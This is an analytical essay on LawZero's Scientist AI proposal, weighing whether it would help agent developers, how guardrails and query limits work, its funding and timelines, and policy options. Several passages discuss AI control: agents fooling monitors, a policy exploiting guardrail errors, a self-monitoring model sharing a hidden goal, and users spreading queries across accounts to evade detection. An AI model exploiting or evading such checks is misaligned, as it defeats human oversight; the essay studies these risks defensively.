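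The other problem is overconfidence. A planner searches for actions that the model rates highly, so it tends to find the model's mistakes, which Bengio and colleagues call "false treasures". A model might wrongly predict, for example, that a robot can take a shortcut through a wall. A Predictor that estimated its own uncertainty well would help a planner avoid such errors.

The amount of spillover would vary between parts of the design:

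| Part of Scientist AI | What agent developers already have | What it could add to agents |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks and training software | The same tools, which LawZero borrows | Little |
| Scaffold | Harnesses that do a similar job | Little |
| Contextualised data | Ordinary text, with some information about its source | Better judgement about which claims to believe |
| Training towards the Bayesian posterior | Methods tested mostly on small problems | Fewer confident mistakes when planning |
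| Explainer | Chain of thought | Reasoning with a probability for each step |
| Guardrail | Monitors that agents may be able to fool | Enough trust to let agents work unsupervised for longer |

Scientist AI's most distinctive parts would also be the most likely to help developers build agents. Its use of existing tools limits how much it would help them, because they gain little from techniques they already have.

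### Why general agents need world models

A 2025 theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind helps explain why the two lines of research overlap. They proved that an agent able to achieve a sufficiently wide range of long-term goals must have learned a model of its environment. The theorem assumes that the environment follows fixed rules and has a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe and eventually reach.

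The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 70 per cent of the time. Researchers have the agent press the button 100 times and let it pursue either of two goals: have the door open at most r times, or have it open more than r times. The agent's first move reveals which goal it has chosen. A competent agent will aim for "more than r" when r is 50 and "at most r" when r is 90. As r rises, it will switch goals somewhere near 70, which reveals the probability it is acting on.

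Let p be the true probability and n the number of presses. If the agent always achieves at least a share 1 − δ of the best possible success rate, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / (n(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.07, or 7 percentage points. More capable agents and agents that can pursue longer goals must therefore have more accurate models. The result does not apply to agents that only look one step ahead.

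The theorem implies that developers of general agents will have to produce world models whether or not anyone builds Scientist AI's Predictor, so some of this progress would happen anyway. But if the lack of an accurate world model is what holds agents back, supplying one would make them easier to build.

The theorem shows that the agents it covers must have world models. It does not imply that an accurate world model is an agent or will turn into one. Having such a model would still make an agent easier to build, just as having an engine makes an aeroplane easier to build. How much easier depends on how hard the remaining parts are to build, which the theorem doesn't address.

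### Why people would add agency

In his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that tools would lose out to agents for two reasons. The economic reason is that companies that wait for human approval will lose business to those that don't. If a task has 20 steps and a person takes ten minutes to approve each one, the approvals take over three hours. An agent that takes ten seconds per step, without waiting for approval, finishes in less than four minutes.

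The other reason is that agency helps a system learn. An agent can choose what data to collect, which experiments to run and how much computing power to use on a problem, whereas a tool has to work with whatever people give it. Gwern therefore expected agents to become better even at prediction, which is supposed to be the tool's strength.

When Wiblin raised a similar worry, Bengio replied that predicting well from existing data and deciding what data to collect are separate problems. Developers could build an agentic system on top of the Predictor to choose the most informative experiments. This may solve the learning problem, but it would do so by adding agency, as Gwern predicted.

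Gwern shows that agents have advantages over tools, but not that every tool must become an agent. Weather models have remained tools because people find their forecasts useful without letting the models act. Governments could also require human approval for dangerous decisions, so that companies could not gain an advantage by removing it. But the market for general AI has moved toward agents, as Gwern predicted. Wiblin wrote that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had been that "the world wants agents, and Scientist AI isn't one."

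### LawZero's plan for an agent

LawZero changed its plans in response to this demand. In April 2026, Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the next step after the guardrail would be to design an agentic Scientist AI. He said his presentations had focused heavily on non-agentic predictors and that he could have explained the plan better.

In his April 2025 talk, Bengio had already described building AI without agency as a possible path towards safe agents. The 2025 paper also suggested that a Scientist AI turned into an agent, together with its guardrails, might be a good starting point for building one with stronger safety guarantees.

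The agent would pursue the user's goal and a safety goal together. Suppose it has three options, and assume for simplicity that success at one goal is independent of success at the other:

| Action | Chance of achieving the user's goal | Chance of meeting the safety goal | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 60% | 59% |
| B | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| C | 80% | 99.9% | 80% |

An agent that considered only the user's goal would choose A. An agent that maximised the chance of meeting both goals would choose B, despite its 10 per cent chance of violating the safety goal. If the guardrail also blocked every action with more than a 1 per cent risk, the agent would choose C. A combined goal therefore needs a limit on risk, both for each action and for the whole task.

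#### An agent that searches for mistakes

Bengio mainly worries that the policy, the part of the system that chooses actions, could learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. In the worst case, where every option is harmful and the errors are independent, an agent that checked 200 options would have a 2 per cent chance of finding a mistake, while a better planner that checked 18,110 would have an 84 per cent chance.

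Bengio proposes using one neural network for both the policy and the guardrail, and training them together. The network would estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and training would avoid pushing the policy towards actions whose risk the guardrail couldn't judge reliably. He accepts that no guardrail could withstand a separate agent trained specifically to defeat it.

He hopes to extend the Predictor's safety guarantee to this agent, but the July paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves safety cases for agentic scaffolds to future work. Extending the proof may be difficult. Training a policy to favour actions with good predicted outcomes would seem to break consequence invariance, so the proof would need a different condition to rule out unintended goals. A scaffold can compare predicted outcomes without breaking the invariance, because ordinary code makes the choice.

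### Does the plan refute the case for a non-agent?

The plan weakens the claim that society can get most of the benefits of AI without building general agents. Bengio is still developing the non-agentic guardrail first, but he now accepts that this will not satisfy the demand for agents.

It also removes one of the original safety arguments, because an agentic Scientist AI would have intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, all three ingredients of a dangerous agent. Its safety would depend on whether people had chosen suitable goals and whether the system followed them.

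The claim about where dangerous goals come from still holds. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* distinguishes explicit agency, which is written in code that people can audit, from implicit agency hidden in the Predictor. A company that writes "book the cheapest flight" into a scaffold knows what goal it has set, but one that trains a model on customer approval may not know what goal the model has learned. Starting with a Predictor that has no goals could therefore be a sensible way to build an agent whose goals people know.

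The plan therefore completes the technical proposal but changes how it works as differential technology development. The original Scientist AI was partly a substitute for agents, as solar power is for coal. An agentic version would be a safer kind of agent, so its benefit would depend on companies using it instead of more dangerous agents. LawZero would also be trying to make capable agents, so any help its research gave to agent development would be intentional.

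Public descriptions still emphasise the non-agentic system. LawZero announced the July paper as the basis for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. In November, Be Giant reported that Scientist AI would first be used as a guardrail, and that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. Both descriptions fit the Predictor, but a government deciding whether to support the whole programme should also consider the agent that may follow.

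### How much would Scientist AI add?

Companies already sell capable agents, so the question is how much Scientist AI would improve them. In October, for example, OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks. A converted Predictor that completed 40 per cent would not advance the best agents, though it might help people who had no access to them. One that completed 60 per cent would improve on the best agents by 14 percentage points.

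Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail might need less computing power than the agent it checks because it could specialise in predicting harm. An early guardrail of this kind, built from an existing language model, would probably add little to what agent developers can already do. Somebody could still misuse it by searching for the actions it rated most harmful, but that wouldn't make it a good general planner.

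Supporters' defence that the project adds nothing new becomes weaker as the project succeeds. To replace agents in research or reliably check the most capable ones, a full-scale Predictor would need to understand the world about as well as they do, or better.

LawZero also hopes that companies will adopt its methods. Bengio believes that learning causes and effects would help the system cope with unfamiliar situations, and that its structured reasoning could make it more capable than current models. If he is right, companies would have a commercial reason to adopt Scientist AI, but also to use the same methods in their agents. Otherwise, there would be less spillover, but companies would have to adopt Scientist AI mainly for its honesty and safety.

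The objection is weaker because agents already exist, so refusing to build Scientist AI would not prevent the danger it might contribute to. Helping developers build slightly better agents could be worth accepting if the guardrail made existing agents much safer. Building Scientist AI would be harder to justify if the Predictor solved a problem that was holding every agent developer back.

### Restricting access

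An operator could try to prevent conversion by keeping the Predictor on its own computers and checking how people use it. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but the scaffold withholds this answer because the guardrail estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing it would lead to harm.

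Conversion would be harder to spot because most of the questions it requires could be ordinary. An agent breaking into a computer might ask whether a program will run, whether a password format is valid and whether a file will open. Each answer might add little to the risk. The 2026 design lets the guardrail consider past queries, which could reveal the pattern. But a user could spread the questions over many accounts, and honest researchers also ask long series of related questions.

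Query limits would slow careful planners more than crude agents. With 100 queries a day, the 200-query agent could finish its task in two days, while the 18,110-query planner would need about six months. Such a limit would also slow researchers who wanted to compare thousands of molecules, so the operator might need to approve higher limits case by case.

These controls protect only the Predictor and would not prevent agent developers from using published methods to train their own. LawZero could publish its safety results and withhold some training details, but that would make it harder for other researchers to check its claims and for companies to adopt the safer design.

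Bengio and colleagues list conversion by hostile actors as one way a rogue AI could emerge. Scientist AI could therefore contribute to a threat that its successor would have to defend against.

### Would the resulting agents be safer?

Spillover would be less worrying if it mainly produced safer agents, and this has some theoretical support. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses Bayesian uncertainty to recognise when pursuing its goal has become risky. It then hands control to a trusted mentor, which could be a person or another system.

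The paper proves that the agent's average performance eventually catches up with that of its best mentor, and that the agent, while pursuing its goal, will not be the first to cause any given event with a sufficiently simple description. For example, if no mentor has ever deleted the laboratory's backups, and that event is simple enough to describe, the agent will not delete them either. So a Bayesian agent can be both useful and guaranteed to avoid certain harms, at least in theory.

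The result depends on an idealised prior over possible worlds, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work. It also leaves open how to stop the agent from creating unsafe successors. The protection also depends on the mentors, because it no longer covers an event once a mentor has caused it.

*Pandora's Toolbox* is more pessimistic. It argues that nobody can verify in general whether an agent is safe on a given input, meaning that it would never request a tool from a forbidden set. People may therefore be able to read an agent's code and still be unable to predict its behaviour. A guardrail avoids part of this problem because it can block forbidden requests as the agent makes them, without predicting them in advance, but somebody still has to know which tools to forbid.

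Even a good design would protect only people who used it properly. In the earlier example, removing the safety goal and the guardrail changes the chosen action from C to A. Anyone who controlled the Predictor could do this without retraining the network, by asking a simpler question and ignoring the guardrail. The same research might give careful companies safer agents and reckless companies more capable ones.

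The balance depends on how many developers keep the safety features. Bengio thinks most companies would choose a safe design if it were just as capable, because they currently have to choose between safety and staying competitive. That is plausible for companies with customers and reputations to protect, but much less so for criminals or for a government that wants an agent to carry out orders a guardrail would block.

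### How to measure spillover

Researchers could measure spillover before anyone builds a full-scale Predictor. LawZero plans two kinds of experiment. In one, it would train small models from scratch with its new methods and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would gradually retrain an existing model and measure whether this improved the model's honesty without making it less capable.

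Both experiments could include a conversion test, in which researchers would put the new model and the ordinary one into the same harness, with the same tools and number of queries, and compare how many tasks each completed. They would run the test with 200 queries and again with 20,000, since a model might make a poor one-step agent but a good planner.

The results would be more informative if reported alongside the gains in honesty and forecasting. If the new training halved a model's confident errors and raised its success rate as an agent only from 30 to 31 per cent, that would be a good trade. If the success rate rose to 50 per cent instead, the same honesty gain would come with a large advance in agent capability. Researchers would also need to test several model sizes, because a small effect in small models might grow with scale.

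The choice of tasks also matters. Bengio said LawZero had found that many open models do worse on standard benchmarks after a little retraining on almost anything, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those tests. A Scientist AI model might therefore look like a worse agent only because retraining had made it less familiar with the tests. New tasks would help avoid this mistake.

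Agent developers could measure how much Scientist AI research carries over to agents by training one agent with a Scientist AI method and another without it, then comparing the computing power each needed to reach the same success rate. If the method cut the requirement from 100 units to 80, using it would be like having 25 per cent more computing power. An independent body could collect these results from several companies, since a company that benefited from the method might prefer not to publish them.

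An operator could gauge demand by recording how many customers fed the system's answers into automated loops, and whether companies gave their agents more freedom after installing the guardrail. If agents became safer per task but companies gave them ten times as many dangerous tasks, total risk could still rise.

LawZero could set limits in advance, then publish less or delay a larger model if test results exceeded them. The limits should be based on how much the work helps agent builders relative to how much it helps safety, as in the race between alignment and capabilities research. Until researchers run such tests, the guardrail is easier to defend than a full-scale Predictor, because it needs to add less to what agent developers already have.

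## Can it match agents and arrive in time?

Even if Scientist AI gave agent developers no help, it would reduce risk only if people used it and it was ready before agents became too dangerous to control. Nobody can yet test the finished system against an agent, but both agents and AI systems without goals have already done important scientific work, which gives some idea of what each does well.

### Results from predictors

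A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a complicated shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding a single shape in the laboratory can take months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict shapes, using ones that laboratories had already found. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper, Evans and colleagues reported a typical error of about 1 ångström in a blind test, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms.

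Weather forecasting is a closer parallel to Scientist AI because forecasters want probabilities. Google DeepMind's GenCast learned from about 40 years of weather records and produces many possible forecasts to show how likely a storm is. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) reports that GenCast was more accurate than the leading conventional system on 97 per cent of 1,320 measures.

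Doctors have also tested a predictor on patients. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, software gave each breast scan in one group a risk score. One radiologist read most of those scans, and two read the ones with the highest scores. In the other group, two radiologists read each scan without the software. Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) that screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with the software and 73.8 per cent without it. The software did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 per cent less common with the software, but that difference could have been due to chance. Earlier results from the trial showed that the software cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

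The trial shows how a prediction can be useful without an agent. The software estimated a risk, a fixed rule determined how many radiologists read the scan, and the radiologists decided whether to call the woman back. A Predictor inside a scaffold would work similarly.

All three systems are narrow, however. Their developers knew which question to ask, had many past cases with known answers, and could measure success. Scientist AI would have to answer questions in any field, including many with no recorded answer. These results are strong evidence that some excellent science doesn't need agents, but only weak evidence that a general Predictor would work.

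### Results from agents

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for fluid flow and one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the speeds in these equations become infinite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A single agent working at the same rate would have needed about a century.

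None of the three predictors could have done this, but the task may not have required agents either. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step, can determine whether an attempt has succeeded. An ordinary search program could use a Predictor to estimate which step was most likely to lead to a proof, try that step, and use the checker to reject any mistakes. The program would have a goal, but people could read that goal in its code, and it could act only by writing mathematics.

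Nobody knows how much longer that would take. Agents can divide a problem among themselves and abandon an approach that is failing, and programmers would struggle to write that judgement into a fixed search. Their ability to cooperate is also part of what makes them dangerous. For example, about 700 of OpenAI's agents worked together in the July attack on Hugging Face.

It is also unclear how much direction came from people. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen it. In November, Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge released a proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). Buckmaster and Alpöge relied heavily on AI, but a project in which mathematicians work with AI is closer to Bengio's plan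 for scientific research than 10,000 agents working on their own.

Biology has no equivalent of the proof checker. Zitnik points out that checking a candidate solution takes almost no effort in mathematics and program search, so researchers have made progress on decades-old problems by generating and scoring huge numbers of candidates. In biomedicine, several "AI scientists", which generate hypotheses, propose experiments and analyse data, have produced findings that laboratories later confirmed. But the evidence that they can complete the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is still often anecdotal.

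### When a search with a checker is enough

A good Predictor saves more time when solutions are slow to check. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate solutions and only one works. If a computer can check one per second, it can check them all in about 17 minutes, and a Predictor would save very little time. If each check is a week-long laboratory test and the laboratory can run ten at once, checking them all takes 100 weeks. A Predictor that ruled out 98 per cent of the wrong candidates and kept the right one would leave about 21, which the laboratory could test in three weeks.

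Scientist AI should therefore have its greatest advantage in fields where tests are slow and expensive, while agents have produced their most impressive results in a field where tests are cheap.

| Result | How people check it | Did it need agency? |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Laboratory measurements | No |
| Weather forecasts | The weather that follows | No |
| Breast screening | Radiologists' examinations and later diagnoses | No |
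| Navier–Stokes proof | A proof checker | Perhaps not, but nobody has shown that a simpler search could find it |
| Biomedical discovery | Laboratory and clinical tests | Not to propose experiments, but a system that ran them without people would be an agent |

Zitnik expects that AI scientists will need to reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results. Scientist AI could use a new result if people included it in the next question, but it wouldn't learn from it permanently until the next training run. An agent that kept learning might do better on a long project, especially if each experiment depended on the one before.

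AlphaFold also relied on data from laboratories that had spent decades choosing proteins, growing crystals and measuring them. In a new field, people or agents have to do that work before a model can learn from the results.

Scientist AI could therefore answer many scientific questions as well as agents or better, but not match them at whole jobs. A drug company might prefer Scientist AI's estimates of which molecules are toxic and still buy an agent to write software and run the laboratory's robots. The commercial pressure to build agents would remain, so the Predictor would more often work alongside agents than replace them.

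### LawZero's money

LawZero began with about US$30 million from donors in June 2025. It had raised more than US$35 million by the time it received a Gates Foundation grant for new benchmarks and algorithms, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*.

In February 2026, Canada and Germany signed a declaration that identified LawZero's work as a possible area for cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On 16 September, LawZero (2026) announced that the two countries had committed up to C$300 million. That is about US$216 million, assuming a Canadian dollar is worth 72 US cents, or roughly six times what LawZero had raised before.

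The money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin and more computing power, some of it in Canada through the companies Hypertec and 5C, Fortin (2026) reported in *ALL IN 2026*. It will not cover the billions of dollars needed for a Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models. Companies, governments or philanthropists would have to provide that, according to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Bengio. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that his "little nonprofit" could not train an agentic version at that scale.

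LawZero is competing with companies like Anthropic. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026 showed revenue of $17 billion in three months and commitments to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

| Item | US dollars |
|---|---|
| LawZero's funds at launch | About 30 million |
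| LawZero's funds after the Gates Foundation grant | More than 35 million |
| Commitment from Canada and Germany | Up to about 216 million |
| A Scientist AI on the scale of the leading models | Billions |
| Anthropic's revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 17 billion |
| Anthropic's future spending commitments | About 895 billion |

The whole government commitment is worth a little more than one day of Anthropic's revenue. The comparison exaggerates the difference in research budgets, because Anthropic's computing commitments stretch over years and much of the computing power will serve its customers. Still, if a full-scale Scientist AI cost $2 billion, LawZero could pay for about a ninth of it with the entire government commitment, while $2 billion would be less than 0.25% of Anthropic's computing commitments. A large AI company could afford to build Scientist AI if it wanted to.

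Bengio doesn't expect the new training method to make a model much more expensive than an ordinary one of the same size, since both use the same kinds of neural network. When Wiblin suggested that a company would need about twice the computing power to train an agent and an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor it, Bengio said that was roughly right, but he thinks a specialised guardrail could be cheaper.

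### Two tracks and a date

LawZero hopes its two tracks of small experiments, training small models from scratch and retraining an existing one, will persuade somebody to fund a full-scale system. Retraining is quicker because most of the training is already done, and it could lead to an early guardrail. But the result would be less trustworthy, because the original model learned to imitate people and may have picked up hidden goals. Training from scratch avoids that problem and is a better test of the real design, but good results in small models may not carry over to large ones.

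Wiblin asked whether LawZero could train a rough version within a year, as a counterpart to GPT-1, the weak language model from 2018 that got many researchers interested in the approach. Bengio replied that this was the plan. He wants LawZero to have an "anytime answer", meaning that it always has something to offer, with stronger guarantees if there is more time. He accepts that the mathematics probably won't apply to the first systems, because they won't meet all of its conditions.

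Be Giant reported a demonstration for 2027. That would be about two years after LawZero's launch and a year after LawZero released the paper with the safety theorem on 2 July 2026.

### Would it come too late?

Critics object that leading AI systems are improving so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter. The dates make this a serious worry. OpenAI took more than four years to get from GPT-1 to ChatGPT. If Scientist AI took as long to get from a first demonstration in 2027 to a widely used product, it would arrive in 2031, three years after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

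The first of Bengio's three main replies is that an early guardrail can be useful long before the full system is ready. If companies add it to their existing monitors, he expects it to reduce the risk somewhat and so allow more time for the rest of the work.

This conflicts with the 2025 paper, which required a guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. But even a weaker guardrail could add to the safeguards companies have now. Wiblin understood that Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor itself, because weaker models did the job less well. If Mythos had a hidden goal, the monitor might share it. Wiblin thought a less intelligent judge might still be valuable if it were built very differently, and Bengio agreed. A guardrail that caught only half of the harmful actions Mythos missed would halve the number that got through. An early version made by retraining an ordinary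 language model would be less independent of Mythos than one built very differently, because it would start with many of the same tendencies.

His second reply is that Scientist AI can reuse existing models, data and software, so it won't take a decade. Bengio also expects advances that companies are working on, such as better memory and models that keep learning after training, to work in Scientist AI. LawZero would not have to repeat all the research that led to today's models, so the comparison with GPT-1 may be too pessimistic. But reuse helps most with problems that companies have already solved. Nobody has yet found how to turn ordinary text into reliable contextualised data or how to bring the Predictor close enough to the Bayesian posterior, so LawZero still has to work out both.

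The third reply is that relying on one approach would be foolish when the stakes are so high and nobody knows what will work. For example, if the companies' safety methods have an 80 per cent chance of being good enough, and Scientist AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of working in time, the chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.9 = 18 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for the companies' methods alone. If failure meant a global catastrophe, that reduction of two percentage points would be worth far more than C$300 million. The benefit would be smaller if Scientist AI tended to succeed only where the companies' methods would have worked anyway.

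Many safety researchers would rather improve those methods. As Wiblin describes their reasoning, if careless mistakes create a 50 per cent risk of disaster, fixing the worst ones might cut it to 10 per cent. Fixing them would then do far more good than working on an alternative with a 10 per cent chance of success. But many people are already working on the most obvious faults, and one more researcher might achieve little. Bengio's argument is strongest for the first few hundred million dollars, because a small experiment could show whether the idea deserves billions.

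Bengio admits that people who work on a project, including himself, are biased towards thinking it will succeed. But his argument doesn't depend on optimism, so a person could think that Scientist AI will probably arrive too late and still want to fund it.

#### Why companies have not built it

Bengio believes honest models might also be more capable, which would give companies a reason to work on them already. But he told Wiblin in April that the companies didn't really understand his approach, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He also thinks competition makes them concentrate on small improvements to their current methods. They have the money to try something different, but it would also take people and attention.

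Wiblin pointed out that if a leading company moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI and the idea failed, it would fall behind its rivals. A company already behind would risk less, and might suddenly overtake the others if the idea worked. Bengio found this plausible. LawZero could make such a bet more attractive by showing that a small model did not lose capability.

### Is it enough to speed up the safer technology?

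Funding alone could produce an early guardrail, but it probably can't deliver a full-scale Predictor before the agents people fear most. Suppose the Predictor needs five more years of work at today's pace, and agents will become too dangerous to control in three years. Funders would have to make the work 67 per cent faster to finish in time. If they could make it only 50 per cent faster, the Predictor would arrive four months late, and delaying the agents by four months would close the gap. Money also can't speed up all of the work, because LawZero has to learn from small models before it designs large ones.

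Governments have several ways to change the order:

| Policy | Effect on Scientist AI | Effect on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding | Speeds it up | Little direct effect |
| Government purchasing | Creates customers for it | Takes some customers away from unchecked agents |
| Liability | Makes a reliable guardrail more valuable | Makes risky agents more expensive |
| Limits on autonomy | Gives people a reason to use tools instead | Slows them directly |
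| Limits on computing power | Slows a full-scale version | Slows them directly |

**Public funding** is the easiest, since Canada and Germany could act without anyone else's agreement, but it poses some risk to LawZero's independence. According to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect itself from both market and government pressure. If it receives the full commitment, two governments will have supplied most of its money. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the investment as a way to strengthen the country's AI capacity. A government with that aim might rather fund a product that Canadian companies can sell than a slow test of whether the safety argument holds.

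Government purchasing could help with adoption, which research grants do not guarantee. A health ministry could require any AI agent it bought to have an independent guardrail, and publish the tests the guardrail had to pass. Governments could also promise in advance to buy the first system that met a certain standard. Developers would then know they had a buyer, and taxpayers would owe nothing if nobody succeeded. The tests would have to measure honesty and missed dangers, or companies would just rename their existing monitors.

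**Liability** can give a company a financial reason to choose the safer product. Suppose an unchecked agent would earn a company $10 million more than a checked one but has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of damage. If the company had to pay for all the damage, its expected cost would be $20 million, so it would choose the checked agent. But a company with assets of only $500 million could lose no more than that, so its expected cost would be $5 million and it would choose the unchecked agent. Compulsory insurance would solve part of this problem, because an insurer would charge more for the riskier product.

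**Limits on autonomy** would restrict agents directly. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He thinks systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence are the most dangerous, and he would apply the strictest rules and liability to them. Systems that lack at least one of the three would face lighter rules. A Predictor would be general and intelligent but have little autonomy, so Aguirre's rules would favour it over an equally capable agent.

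A short program can supply the missing autonomy, so regulators would have to judge the whole system, including its scaffold and how people use it, and judge it again whenever either changed. The stricter rules would also apply to the agentic Scientist AI that LawZero plans. Aguirre also wants to cap the computing power developers use for training, and a low enough cap would hold back a full-scale Predictor along with its rivals.

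A broad limit on autonomy would also be expensive now that so many businesses use agents. Governments could start with a narrower rule against using untrusted AI to design the next generation. This is Bengio's most urgent request to AI companies, and he told 80,000 Hours that it should be very high on the political agenda. Such a rule would affect only a few companies, and it would slow the process most likely to leave Scientist AI behind. It would be hard to enforce, because agents already do much of the routine work at these companies and the line between helping with research and directing it is unclear. But the rule could allow companies to use any system whose honesty they had demonstrated to independent experts, which would give the richest AI developers a reason to help build such a system.
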